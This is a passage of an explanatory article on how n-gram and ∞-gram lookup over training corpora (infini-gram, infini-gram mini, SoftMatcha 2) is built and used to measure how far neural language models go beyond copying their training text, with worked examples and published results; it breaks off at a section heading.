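# Measuring how far language models go beyond n-gram lookup in their training data

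## What an n-gram table is and what it means to exceed one

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the tokens so far. This is called next-token prediction, and chatbots use it to generate their answers one token at a time. Today's large language models are neural networks trained on a body of text, called the corpus, that can run to trillions of tokens.

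Counting is a much older way to predict the next token. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram model estimates the next token from how often each token followed the preceding n−1 tokens in a corpus. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the mathematics to Andrey Markov, who in 1913 sorted 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into vowels and consonants and computed how likely a vowel was, given the one or two letters before it. IBM's speech recognition group revived the method in the 1970s, and it remained a standard tool until neural networks displaced it.

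Researchers have since also used n-gram counts to measure how far a language model goes beyond looking text up. A table of these counts records only which tokens followed which. If a model predicts a token correctly and a table built from the same training text does not, the model has done something the table cannot do. The amount by which the model outperforms the table is one such measure.

### A table built by hand

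Here is a corpus of five sentences. Each word counts as one token, and so does each full stop.

1. the cat sat on the mat .
2. the cat sat on the rug .
3. the dog sat on the mat .
4. the dog ate the fish .
5. a cat ate the fish .

The n-gram estimate is a single division:

P(token | context) = count(context + token) / count(context)

With n = 3, the context is the last two tokens. The context "on the" occurs three times in the corpus; "mat" follows it twice and "rug" once. The estimate for "mat" is therefore 2/3 and the estimate for "rug" is 1/3. The same division fills in the rest of the table, part of which looks like this:

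| Context | Next tokens and their counts | Estimated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| on the | mat 2, rug 1 | mat 0.67, rug 0.33 |
| the cat | sat 2 | sat 1.00 |
| the dog | sat 1, ate 1 | sat 0.50, ate 0.50 |
| a cat | ate 1 | ate 1.00 |
| ate the | fish 2 | fish 1.00 |

To continue "the dog sat on the", the model takes the last two tokens, finds the row for "on the" and predicts "mat". The word "dog" doesn't affect the prediction because it lies outside the two-token window.

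An n-gram table can fail on sentences that the corpus doesn't contain, such as "the cat ate the fish". The corpus has "the cat" twice, and "sat" follows both times, so the estimate for "ate" is 0/2. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so this one zero gives an ordinary English sentence a probability of zero. In "a dog ate the fish", the estimate for "ate" is 0/0, which is undefined, because the context "a dog" never occurs in the corpus.

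The usual remedy is backoff, which shortens the context until the corpus contains it. Dropping "a" from "a dog" leaves "dog", which occurs twice, once before "sat" and once before "ate", so the estimate for "ate" becomes 1/2.

The repair is messier for "the cat ate" because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. Shortening the context to "cat" gives "ate" a probability of 1/3, but "sat" already has all the probability after "the cat". Classical methods lower the probabilities of sequences that did occur to free some for the rest. A cruder method, called stupid backoff, multiplies the estimate from the shorter context by a fixed weight such as 0.4 (here giving 0.13) and doesn't require the total to be 1. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) introduced the ∞-gram model, which has no fixed n and uses the longest ending of the prompt found in the corpus. It shortens the context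 only when the whole context is missing from the corpus. Since "the cat" does occur, "ate" would keep its probability of zero.

Longer contexts are more informative but much rarer, which limits how large n can usefully be. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the works of Shakespeare, which contain 884,647 tokens, 29,066 of them distinct. That vocabulary allows about 7 × 10^17 different 4-grams, nearly all of which never occur. Only six different tokens follow "It cannot be" in the corpus. A 4-gram model built from these counts mostly copies Shakespeare, and the text it generated included "It cannot be but so", a phrase taken directly from *King John*.

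Backoff also doesn't account for similarity between different words. The toy corpus doesn't contain "puppy", so after the prompt "a puppy" the table backs off to single-token frequencies and predicts "the", the most frequent token (9 of 33). Jurafsky and Martin write that n-gram models can generalize from training to test examples only when the words are the same. A neural model can exceed the table here because it represents words as points in a continuous space, where words from similar contexts lie close together, so what it learned about "dog" can carry over to "puppy".

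### The claim that a model is a lookup table

People have often described language models as lookup devices, though they do not all mean the same thing. The description is informative only when someone says what the lookup table contains and where its entries came from, because any program that maps a finite set of inputs to outputs could be written out as a table, including one that does arithmetic perfectly.

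The best-known description in this family comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which argued that a language model stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, guided by probabilities of how they combine and without reference to meaning. Bender has kept defending the phrase, saying in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance" (*Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, The Student Life). Salvaggio (2026) calls the parrot analogy "increasingly contested" and notes that Bender and co-author Margaret Mitchell published updates on it in 2026.

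In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati (2024) called language models "n-gram models on steroids" and estimated that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, was roughly a 3,001-gram model. He meant the comparison loosely. He contrasts language models with databases, which retrieve data exactly, and describes what the models do as "approximate retrieval", a word-by-word reconstruction that mixes and matches. A literal table of 3,001-gram counts would have no entry for almost every long prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 3,000-token contexts has more than 14,000 digits, while a corpus of a few trillion tokens contains at most a few trillion of them.

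Kambhampati's evidence came from planning puzzles about stacking blocks. Renaming the objects and actions leaves the logic of a puzzle unchanged but makes its wording unfamiliar. Conventional planning software handles the renamed puzzles easily, but GPT-4 solved only 1 of 600, compared with 210 of 600 ordinary ones, according to figures later published in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025). This is roughly what we would expect if success depended on familiar text. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, did much better on the same tests, solving 587 of the ordinary puzzles and 317 of the renamed ones. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that such training gradually compiles reasoning into retrieval, and they left open whether these models go beyond approximate retrieval. All of these models are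 now old, and the results are useful here mainly for the logic of the test.

*The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) disputes comparisons of language models to a database (Jaron Lanier), a blurry JPEG of the web (Ted Chiang) and a card catalog (Farrell and colleagues). Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas made exact lookup impossible by replacing most content words in a passage with invented ones, keeping word order, small grammatical words and endings such as -ed. They then asked models to translate the result into English. Within a longer passage of such text, one model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". The original, from an unpublished text, had "a second chair".

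An n-gram table could not do this, since no corpus contains "dwushed a ghanc". To rule out recall of the passage itself, the researchers also used a sports article on the day it appeared. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized American football and a one-year, $12 million contract, though it named the wrong teams and turned years of "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth". The paper relies largely on worked examples like these, so it gives better evidence that the ability exists than of how reliable it is. It also doesn't rule out a looser kind of lookup, in which the model matches the grammatical structure of a passage to structures common in its training text. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas would not object much to that, since they call the process pattern matching themselves and dispute the idea that pattern matching is a poor substitute for intelligence.

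So a comparison with n-gram counts tests only the narrowest of these claims, that a model's predictions are the ones that exact runs of training text would give. The advantage of this claim is that someone can check it with arithmetic. Kambhampati's view that models do approximate retrieval could still be true even if they far exceed any n-gram table. So could Bender's view, since it concerns meaning, and a program might exceed every table and still lack understanding in Bender's sense.

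High accuracy does not settle even the narrow claim that a model does more than table lookup. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes a model that learned to write correct programs for a virtual robot in response to more than 90% of prompts, and notes that this still left open whether such models are "implementing huge lookup tables". Researchers then probed the model's internal state. The alternative is to build an n-gram table and compare its outputs with the model's, which requires no access to the model's internals.

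### Four measures of agreement

Comparisons of this kind rely on four measures.

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which two predictors rank the same token first. After "on the", "ate the", "the cat" and "a cat", the toy table ranks "mat", "fish", "sat" and "ate" first. If a neural model's first choices are "mat", "fish", "sat" and "sat", the two agree at three of the four positions, or 75%. A predictor's accuracy is calculated the same way, by comparing its first choices with the tokens that actually come next in a text.

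Top-1 agreement ignores confidence and every token below first place, while total variation distance compares the whole distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities for each token. For example, if after "on the" the table gives "mat" 0.67 and "rug" 0.33, while the model gives "mat" 0.50, "rug" 0.30 and "floor" 0.20, the differences are 0.17, 0.03 and 0.20. They sum to 0.40, so the distance is 0.20. This is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common.

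Perplexity measures how well a predictor fits real text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the predictor gave to the actual tokens. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens would have the same perplexity. Lower is better, and 1 is perfect. Jurafsky and Martin report that models built from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* had perplexities of 962 with single-word frequencies, 170 with 2-grams and 109 with 3-grams. Perplexity is infinite if even one actual token gets a probability of zero, so a table that assigns zeros has to be adjusted before it can be scored this way.

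Rank correlation is a coarser measure, which compares only the order of two sets of numbers. Suppose the corpus counts give five phrases probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, and a model gives them 0.70, 0.15, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.02. The corpus ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. Spearman's formula, for n items without ties, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Two items differ by one rank each, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no overall tendency either way, and −1 means the reverse order. Because only the order matters, a model can assign much higher probabilities than the counts do and still have a rank correlation of 1 with them.

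### Why two accuracies do not fix the excess

Suppose a language model correctly predicts 70% of the tokens in a test text (an invented figure) and a table correctly predicts 47% (the accuracy that Liu and colleagues measured for the ∞-gram model on human-written text). The 23-point difference is the share of tokens on which the model goes beyond lookup only if the model also correctly predicts every token that the table does.

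It need not. The model and the table may succeed on different tokens. The two shares add up to 117%, so they must overlap on at least 17% of tokens, and they cannot overlap on more than 47%. The two extremes look like this:

| Share of tokens | Most overlap | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 47% | 17% |
| Only the model right | 23% | 53% |
| Only the table right | 0% | 30% |
| Neither right | 30% | 0% |

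The same two accuracies are thus compatible with a model that exceeds the table on 23% of tokens and with one that exceeds it on 53%. If the two predictors' successes were statistically independent, the figure would be 0.70 × 0.53, or about 37%. Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives only the difference between the second row and the third, which is the same in every case.

In practice, the tokens that two predictors get right don't fully overlap. Liu and colleagues found that the ∞-gram model correctly predicted more than 20% of the tokens to which Llama-2, a family of neural models from Meta, had given very low probability. To account for this, an evaluation can record whether each predictor was correct on every token and count the four cases directly.

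The "both right" row counts the successes that lookup could explain, but the model may not have used lookup to get them. It may predict "fish" after "ate the" by some route that has nothing to do with stored text, and its prediction would still match the table's. The "only the model right" row is firmer evidence that the model goes beyond lookup, but only relative to one table. A table with a longer context or a better backoff rule might predict some of those tokens correctly.

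### Open corpora and the models trained on them

All of this assumes that the table and the model are built from the same text. If they are not, a token that seems to exceed lookup may appear in a training document that the table lacks, and a token that seems to match lookup may come from a document that the model was not trained on. The choice of text greatly affects the counts. Jurafsky and Martin generated sentences from n-gram models of Shakespeare and of the *Wall Street Journal*, and found little overlap even in small phrases.

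Meta did not release the Llama-2 training corpus, and Liu and colleagues built their table from a different, public one. Their result is good evidence that lookup and neural prediction succeed on different tokens, but it cannot show how many of Llama-2's successes a table built from its own training text would have matched.

Most leading developers keep their training data private, so researchers use the few models whose training data is public. The Pile is a collection of mostly English text that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020. It draws on 22 sources, including scientific papers, books, computer code and web pages, and Liu and colleagues count 380 billion tokens in it. EleutherAI later trained the Pythia models on the Pile, in sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It trained all of them on the data in the same order and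 published copies saved at many points during training, so researchers can follow how a model's predictions change.

Dolma is larger, at about 3 trillion tokens. The Allen Institute for AI assembled it, trained the first OLMo models on it, and released the text, models and training code.

Besides the corpus, the comparison requires a table built with the model's tokenizer, so Liu and colleagues had to build a second index of the Pile for models with a different tokenizer. The test text must also be absent from the corpus, or the answer can be looked up in a copy of the test text. Liu and colleagues therefore removed training documents that shared too many n-grams with their test text. They concede that leaks are hard to identify, because an identical sentence may be a leaked test item or just a common quotation.

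After pretraining, developers commonly train a model further on written demonstrations or on its own successful answers, and none of that text is in the original corpus. A table built from the Pile or Dolma therefore fits best with a model that has had no such further training. Pythia models meet this condition, but they are small and old by current standards, and the public corpora are not enough to determine whether results on them carry over to the largest commercial models.

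## Counting any phrase in trillions of tokens

The obvious way to build an n-gram table is to store every distinct n-gram in the corpus with its count. Most large tables of this kind stopped at n = 5 because of their size. Liu and colleagues estimated that a full 5-gram table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes (TB).

The tables grow so fast because long phrases rarely repeat. Most runs of twenty tokens occur only once, and each needs its own entry, while "on the" needs only one entry even if it occurs a billion times. In 2006 Google researchers fit a 5-gram table of a trillion tokens into 24 gigabytes by keeping only the frequent n-grams. That makes the table much less useful for checking whether a model could have copied a phrase, since the phrase may be rare.

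A table of n-grams of every length would be much larger still. Liu and colleagues eventually indexed 5 trillion tokens in about 6 billion documents, which they calculate contain at least 2 quadrillion different n-grams.

### Sorting the text once

A suffix array makes it possible to count phrases without storing any counts. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end. Take the text "aabaca", where each letter stands for a token. Its suffixes, starting from positions 1 to 6, are "aabaca", "abaca", "baca", "aca", "ca" and "a". In alphabetical order they look like this:

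| Row | Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | aabaca | 1 |
| 3 | abaca | 2 |
| 4 | aca | 4 |
| 5 | baca | 3 |
| 6 | ca | 5 |

The suffix array is the last column: 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. The computer stores these numbers and the original text, and reads a suffix from the text when it needs one.

Suffixes that begin with the same phrase are in neighbouring rows, just as words that begin with "pre" are together in a dictionary. To count a phrase, the program therefore needs only the first and last matching rows. For "a" these are rows 1 and 4, so "a" occurs 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 times. For "ab" both are row 3, so "ab" occurs once. The n-gram estimate of the probability of "b" after "a" is 1/4.

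Every phrase in the text is the beginning of some suffix, so the same array can count phrases of 2 tokens or 1,000, and n no longer has to be fixed in advance.

To find the first and last rows, the program uses binary search. It looks at the middle row, decides which half must contain the phrase, and repeats this on that half. Doubling the corpus adds one step. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) puts a lookup in a corpus of this scale at about 40 steps, each with two disk reads, one from the array and one from the text. The length of the phrase barely affects lookup time, because reading from disk takes far longer than comparing a few more tokens. In tests on corpora of 0.36 and 1.4 trillion tokens, Liu and colleagues measured average times of 13 to 20 milliseconds for phrases of 2 to 1,000 tokens.

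The matching rows also contain the phrase's positions in the corpus, so a researcher can find the documents and read the phrase in context, which a table of counts doesn't allow.

### The ∞-gram model

With counts available for any length, the ∞-gram model becomes practical on a large corpus. Let s be the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the corpus. The probability of a next token w is

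P∞(w | prompt) = count(s + w) / count(s)

The effective n is one plus the number of tokens in s. If the last token of the prompt is missing from the corpus, s is empty, its count is the size of the corpus, and the estimate is the frequency of w in the corpus.

In the five-sentence corpus from the previous section, the prompt "a dog sat on the" never occurs, but "dog sat on the" occurs once, so s has four tokens and the effective n is 5. The next word in that one occurrence is "mat", which gets a probability of 1. A 3-gram table uses only "on the" and divides the probability between "mat" and "rug".

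These estimates always add up to 1. Each occurrence of s in the corpus is followed by exactly one token, so if we add up count(s + w) over every possible w, we get count(s) again, and count(s) divided by itself is 1. (The last phrase in a text has nothing after it. Infini-gram, the search engine that Liu and colleagues built, puts a separator token between documents, and the separator counts as the next token there.)

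This argument fails for classical backoff, which shortens the context whenever count(s + w) is zero, so different candidates can end up with different contexts. That is why the probabilities after "the cat" in the toy corpus added up to more than 1. The ∞-gram model shortens the context only when count(s) is zero, which depends on the prompt alone, so it divides every candidate's count by the same number.

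The drawback is that the ∞-gram model gives many tokens a probability of zero. Liu and colleagues therefore measure perplexity only after mixing its estimates with those of a neural model.

If only one token ever follows s in the corpus, that token gets a probability of 1 and all others get 0. Liu and colleagues call such an estimate sparse. The amount of evidence behind a sparse estimate varies widely. In one trillion-token corpus, "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" appears 42 times, and "Approach" follows every time, completing the title of a well-known textbook. But a context that occurs only once, like "dog sat on the" in the toy corpus, also gives a sparse estimate. Even the 42 occurrences may not all be independent evidence, since web corpora contain many copies of the same document.

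When Liu and colleagues ran the model on held-out documents from the Pile, more than 90% of tokens had an effective n of at least 5, and the median was 7. For most tokens, a 5-gram table would have discarded context that had a match in the corpus.

The program can find s without trying every possible length, because if an ending occurs in the corpus, so do all shorter endings. It can try lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until one fails, then search between the last two. When it works through a document token by token, it can also use the fact that the effective n rises by at most one from each token to the next. A bigger rise would mean that the previous token had a longer match than the one found. This second shortcut reduced the average time per token from 135 to 20 milliseconds on the 1.4-trillion-token corpus.

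### What infini-gram needs

Infini-gram stores each token in 2 bytes, which is enough for a vocabulary of up to 65,536 tokens. Each token's entry in the suffix array takes another 5 bytes, for a total of 7 bytes per token. An index of 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10 TB, roughly a third of the space of the 5-gram table, and works for n-grams of any length.

Liu and colleagues built this index for RedPajama, an open reproduction of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model. It took about two days on one machine with 128 processors and a terabyte of memory. They also indexed Dolma, the Pile and the web-text corpus C4, bringing the total to 5 trillion tokens.

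Building the array requires holding the text in memory, so the program splits a large corpus into parts, sorts each part separately and adds up the counts at query time. Because counts can be added this way, researchers can also combine indexes of different corpora, or subtract the counts of unwanted documents, without re-sorting. Once built, the index stays on disk, and queries need little memory and no graphics processors. The team opened it to the public through a website and a programming interface, which had answered more than 800 million queries by October 2025, according to Liu.

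### A smaller index for more text

At seven bytes per token, an index of the whole web would still be very large. Common Crawl, the public archive that supplies most of the text in open training corpora, holds about a petabyte (1,000 TB). *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the suffix array with an FM-index, a related but compressed structure that biologists use to search genomes.

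The FM-index relies on the Burrows–Wheeler transform, which goes through the sorted suffixes and writes down the letter that comes just before each one. Here it is for "aabaca", with "$" marking the end of the text and sorting before every letter:

| Sorted suffix | Letter before it |
|---|---|
| $ | a |
| a$ | c |
| aabaca$ | $ |
| abaca$ | a |
| aca$ | b |
| baca$ | a |
| ca$ | a |

The transform is the right-hand column, "ac$abaa". Copies of the same letter appear in the same order in this column as at the start of the sorted suffixes. For example, the third "a" in the column is the same "a" that begins the third suffix starting with "a", which is "abaca$". This lets the program jump from any suffix to the one that starts one letter earlier.

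It counts a phrase by working backwards from the last letter to the first. To count "aba", it first finds the four suffixes that start with "a". The letters before them are "c", "$", "a" and "b". Only one is a "b", so "ba" occurs once, at the start of the suffix "baca$". The letter before that suffix is "a", so "aba" also occurs once.

Because the program can jump backwards like this, it doesn't need the whole suffix array. Infini-gram mini keeps only one entry in 32. If a match has no stored position, the program jumps back until it reaches an entry that has one, then adds the number of jumps to that position. For example, if it reaches a stored position of 100 after three jumps, the match is at 103. The program can also rebuild the text by jumping backwards, so it needs no separate copy. The transform compresses well because common letters can have shorter codes.

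The resulting index is 44% as large as the text. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 TB of text, including the Pile and three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025. Indexing it all would have taken one machine 50 days, or 75 machines 19 hours. Liu's thesis reports a later extension to 83 TB of text, with an index of 36.9 TB.

Xu and colleagues describe the infini-gram mini index as 7% of the size of a standard suffix array, meaning one with a 5-byte entry for every byte of text. Infini-gram needs only one entry per token, so the saving over infini-gram is smaller. At 7 bytes per token, the Pile's 380 billion tokens take up about 2.7 TB in infini-gram, compared with 0.59 TB in infini-gram mini, a reduction of more than three-quarters.

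Queries are slower in exchange. On the Pile, Liu reports 106 milliseconds for a 10-byte phrase and 696 for a 100-byte phrase, while infini-gram takes 13 for either. The time grows with the length of the phrase because the backward search takes one step per byte. In DCLM-baseline, the largest single corpus at 17 TB of filtered web text, counting a 1,000-byte phrase took 25 seconds. That is acceptable for checking a few thousand test questions, but slow for computing an estimate at every token of a long document.

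### One disk read, and near matches

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) instead uses more disk space to answer queries faster. It also adds a search for phrases that are similar to the query but not identical.

A suffix array is slow mainly because each step of the binary search may require another read from disk. SoftMatcha 2 avoids most of these reads by storing the phrases themselves in sorted order. With a maximum phrase length of two, the sorted list for "aabaca" is "aa", "ab", "ac", "ba" and "ca". The program also keeps every third phrase, "aa" and "ba", in memory. Since "ac" falls between these two, the program can find it by reading only the block of the list that begins with "aa".

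In practice, SoftMatcha 2 uses a maximum length of 12 tokens and needs one disk read per exact query. On FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, Yoneda and colleagues found that 95% of queries finished within 0.34 milliseconds, compared with 11.05 milliseconds for infini-gram on the same machine. The index takes up 21.6 TB including the raw text, compared with 9.9 TB for infini-gram, even though SoftMatcha 2 stores repeated phrases only once.

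Yoneda and colleagues limited SoftMatcha 2 searches to 12 tokens because people rarely type longer ones. An ∞-gram model has to find the longest match for its context, and that match is often longer than 12 tokens, so SoftMatcha 2 can't replace infini-gram for lookup baselines.

For near matches, the system represents each word as a vector and looks for phrases whose words are close to those in the query. It also allows for added or missing words, with a small penalty for words like "the" and a larger one for words that carry more information. A phrase's score is close to the similarity of its worst-matching word. For example, "bronze medals" scores about 0.62 against "gold medal", because the similarity is 0.63 between "bronze" and "gold" and 0.85 between "medals" and "medal".

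Trying every combination of similar words is impractical for long queries. With ten alternatives per word, a six-word query has a million candidates, nearly all of which nobody has ever written. SoftMatcha 2 uses the corpus to discard these candidates early. For "olympics gold medal", it first lists words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It extends each one with words similar to "gold" and drops the two-word phrases that the corpus lacks. It then extends only the remaining phrases with words similar to "medal". Discarding phrases this way misses no matches, because a phrase can't occur in the corpus if its beginning doesn't.

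With this and two related shortcuts, each additional query token multiplied the number of lookups by 2.30 on average, compared with 5.17 without them. At those rates, five additional tokens multiply the lookups by about 64 with the shortcuts and about 3,700 without them. In the full FineWeb-Edu corpus, 95% of near-match searches finished within 0.28 seconds.

### What these searches miss

The phrase "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times in FineWeb-Edu, while "Olympic gold medalist", without the s, occurs 95,816 times. An exact search or n-gram table lookup for the first phrase would miss more than 99% of the combined occurrences, which is why near matches are needed. A low count therefore shows only that one wording of a fact is rare in a corpus, even if the fact itself is common.

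SoftMatcha 2 gives "olympics silver medalist" a score of 84.8%, higher than the 82.0% for "olympic gold medallist", which differs from the query only in spelling. Word vectors capture what kind of thing a word refers to, and gold and silver medals are the same kind of thing. For someone checking whether a corpus contains the answer to a question, a near match like this could be the wrong answer. The system also compares individual words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States". Near matches are useful for finding passages for a person to read, but they are a poor substitute for counts.

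Search results also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Infini-gram searches for token numbers, and a tokenizer may give the same letters different numbers depending on capitalization or on whether they begin a word. Yoneda and colleagues ran 400 short queries and found that infini-gram returned nothing for 12.3% of them, compared with 5.8% for their own exact search of the same corpus. They attribute the difference to capitalization and word position. A tokenizer that splits words into more pieces also increases the effective n, because the same matching phrase contains more tokens, so values from models with different tokenizers are not directly comparable.

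Infini-gram mini avoids the tokenizer by indexing raw bytes, but its counts still depend on capitals and punctuation, and a search for "cat" also counts the "cat" in "education". SoftMatcha 2 works with whole words, which suits people searching a corpus but doesn't give the counts needed for comparison with a model that predicts parts of words. When Yoneda and colleagues tried the Llama-2 tokenizer instead, it split "chocolate" into "ch", "oc" and "olate", and the search for similar pieces returned many spurious matches. For comparison with a model's next-token probabilities, infini-gram with that model's tokenizer is still the natural choice.

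A researcher might ask how many documents mention both a country and its capital, at any distance from each other. N-gram counts can't answer this because the words in between vary. Infini-gram can find the positions of each phrase, look up the documents they belong to, and keep the documents that appear in both lists. It also accepts combinations, such as either "natural language processing" or "artificial intelligence" together with either "deep learning" or "machine learning". The work grows with the number of matches because Infini-gram has to look up the document for each one.

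Infini-gram mini does not store most of those positions, so it has to recover each missing one by jumping back through the text. For a phrase with millions of matches, this takes so long that Xu and colleagues call it impractical. The largest searchable collection of text is therefore good for checking whether a particular passage occurs, but not for counting how often two ideas appear in the same document.

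## How well lookup predicts text and what it adds to a neural model

Liu and colleagues tested how well the ∞-gram model, with its longest-match rule, predicts human-written text. From the Pile's validation set, they took 50 documents per domain, such as patents, emails and computer code, and cut each to 1,024 tokens, which gave about 50,000 tokens per domain. The reference corpus, which the model searches for matches, was the Pile's 360-billion-token training set.

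They counted a token as predicted if the ∞-gram model gave it a probability above 0.5. This is quicker to compute than a full ranking, and it counts only top-ranked tokens, because only one token can have more than half the probability. But it misses correct top-ranked tokens with lower probabilities, such as 0.4, so the true accuracy is slightly higher than the figures below.

The ∞-gram model correctly predicted 47% of the tokens, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model built from the same corpus. Its accuracy rose with the effective n and passed 75% at an effective n of 16 or more. Accuracy depended little on how often the matching context occurred in the corpus.

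Most of lookup's success comes from contexts that had only one continuation in the corpus, which give what is called a sparse estimate. More than half of the tokens had a sparse estimate, and the ∞-gram model was right on 75% of them. If exactly half of the estimates were sparse, they would account for 37.5 of the 47 percentage points of accuracy. The other half would supply the remaining 9.5 points, an accuracy of only 19%. The 0.5 rule is also harder to meet for these tokens, because several candidates share the probability.

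The ∞-gram model's correct predictions were often easy ones. Liu and colleagues found that it was good at finishing long words that the tokenizer splits, such as "hippopotamus", and common phrases such as "born in". It could also complete "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr". It was much worse at predicting the first token of a name, which requires knowing the fact. The 47% of tokens it predicted correctly therefore contain well under half of the information in a text.

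### Clearing the test documents from the corpus

A single copy of a test document in the training data is enough to spoil this test. The ∞-gram model always uses the longest match, however rare, so it would match the copy within a few tokens and reproduce the rest.

Liu and colleagues therefore deleted a training document if at least 80% of its 13-grams also occurred in the Pile's validation and test sets. This removed about 1.3 million of the Pile's 211 million training documents, or 0.6%. Roughly three-quarters of the deleted documents were code from GitHub.

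The rule can miss a long training document that contains a short test document, because the 80% is measured against the training document. A web page of 10,000 tokens that reprints a test document of 1,000 tokens shares only about 10% of its 13-grams with the test set. A stricter threshold would remove more of these pages, but it would also remove more documents that overlap for legitimate reasons, such as sharing a common licence notice.

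### Tokens that Llama-2 predicted badly

Liu and colleagues then looked at the probabilities that three sizes of Llama-2 gave to the same tokens. Tokens that were easy for the neural models tended to be easy for the ∞-gram model too, but the match was far from perfect. On the tokens that Llama-2 predicted worst, the ∞-gram model was right more than 20% of the time, and about 50% of the time when its estimate was sparse. If the two predictors failed on the same tokens, both figures would be close to zero.

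Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models*, found that Llama-2 7B correctly predicted 64.4% of tokens in the Pile's validation set and the ∞-gram model 49.2%. The share that only Llama-2 predicted correctly could be between 15.2% and 50.8%, depending on how much the two models' correct predictions overlap.

If the ∞-gram model is right on at least a fifth of the 35.6% of tokens that Llama-2 missed, then it alone predicted at least about 7% of all tokens. That leaves at most 42% that both predicted and at least 22% that only Llama-2 predicted. This estimate is rough because it combines two experiments with different scoring rules. Kim and colleagues also used a 383-billion-token version of the Pile, which may still have contained some text that Liu and colleagues had removed. Even so, the simple difference of 15 points is probably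 too low an estimate of the share that only Llama-2 predicted.

### Mixing the two predictors

If two predictors make different errors, a combination of them may do better than either. Liu and colleagues took a weighted average:

P(token | prompt) = λ × P∞(token | prompt) + (1 − λ) × P_neural(token | prompt)

Here λ is the weight of the ∞-gram model, between 0 and 1. The combined model uses one weight for sparse estimates and another for the rest, both chosen to give the lowest perplexity on the validation set.

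As *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) notes for a related model, such a mixture improves the prediction of a token whenever lookup gives that token a higher probability than the neural model does. λ affects only the size of the improvement. With λ = 0.3, if the neural model gives the right token 0.02 and the table gives it 1, the mixture gives it 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.314, almost 16 times as much as the neural model alone. If the neural model gives the right token 0.6 and the table gives it 0, the mixture gives it 0.42, a loss of only 30%. Perplexity depends on the product of these probabilities, so one such gain outweighs seven such losses, which together multiply the product by 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08.

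Liu and colleagues express the result as the share of the distance to a perfect perplexity of 1 that the mixture covers:

improvement = 1 − (mixed perplexity − 1) / (neural perplexity − 1)

GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 6.51 on the Pile's test set, which fell to 5.85 in the mixture. The improvement is 1 − 4.85/5.51, or 12%. The same calculation gives the last column here:

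| Model | Trained on the Pile | Perplexity alone | Mixed with ∞-gram | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion parameters | no | 14.61 | 9.93 | 34% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | yes | 8.61 | 7.36 | 16% |
| GPT-J, 6.7 billion | yes | 6.51 | 5.85 | 12% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | not public | 5.83 | 5.06 | 16% |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | not public | 4.65 | 4.20 | 12% |

(Llama-2 has a different tokenizer, so its perplexities are not comparable with those of the other models.)

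GPT-2 and GPT-Neo are similar in size, but GPT-2 gained about twice as much from the n-gram table. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages, so the table also gave it new text, such as patents and emails, that GPT-Neo had already trained on. A large improvement for a model like GPT-2 therefore combines the value of lookup with the value of more data.

Within each family, larger models generally improved less. A larger reference corpus increased the improvement. When Liu and colleagues added RedPajama, the improvement for the largest Llama-2 rose from 12% to 19%. With this bigger corpus, the mixture with the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 reached a perplexity of 4.42, better than the 70-billion-parameter model on its own.

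These figures may be too favourable to lookup, because copies of test documents could have slipped through the filter. To check, Liu and colleagues used Wikipedia articles created between April and August 2023, after both corpora were compiled. Mixing improved the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 by 0 to 6%, depending on the month, compared with 23% on the Pile's test set. Undetected copies could explain part of this drop. So could the code and other repetitive material in the Pile's test set, which suits exact matching better than new encyclopedia articles do. When a separate program set the weight for each token according to the length and frequency of its matches, the improvement on the new articles rose to between 3% and 20%.

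All of these models date from 2019 to 2023. The gain shrank as models grew, so it would probably be smaller still for the much stronger models of 2026, but we can't infer how much smaller from results on GPT-2 and Llama-2.

### What a gain means for a model trained on the same text

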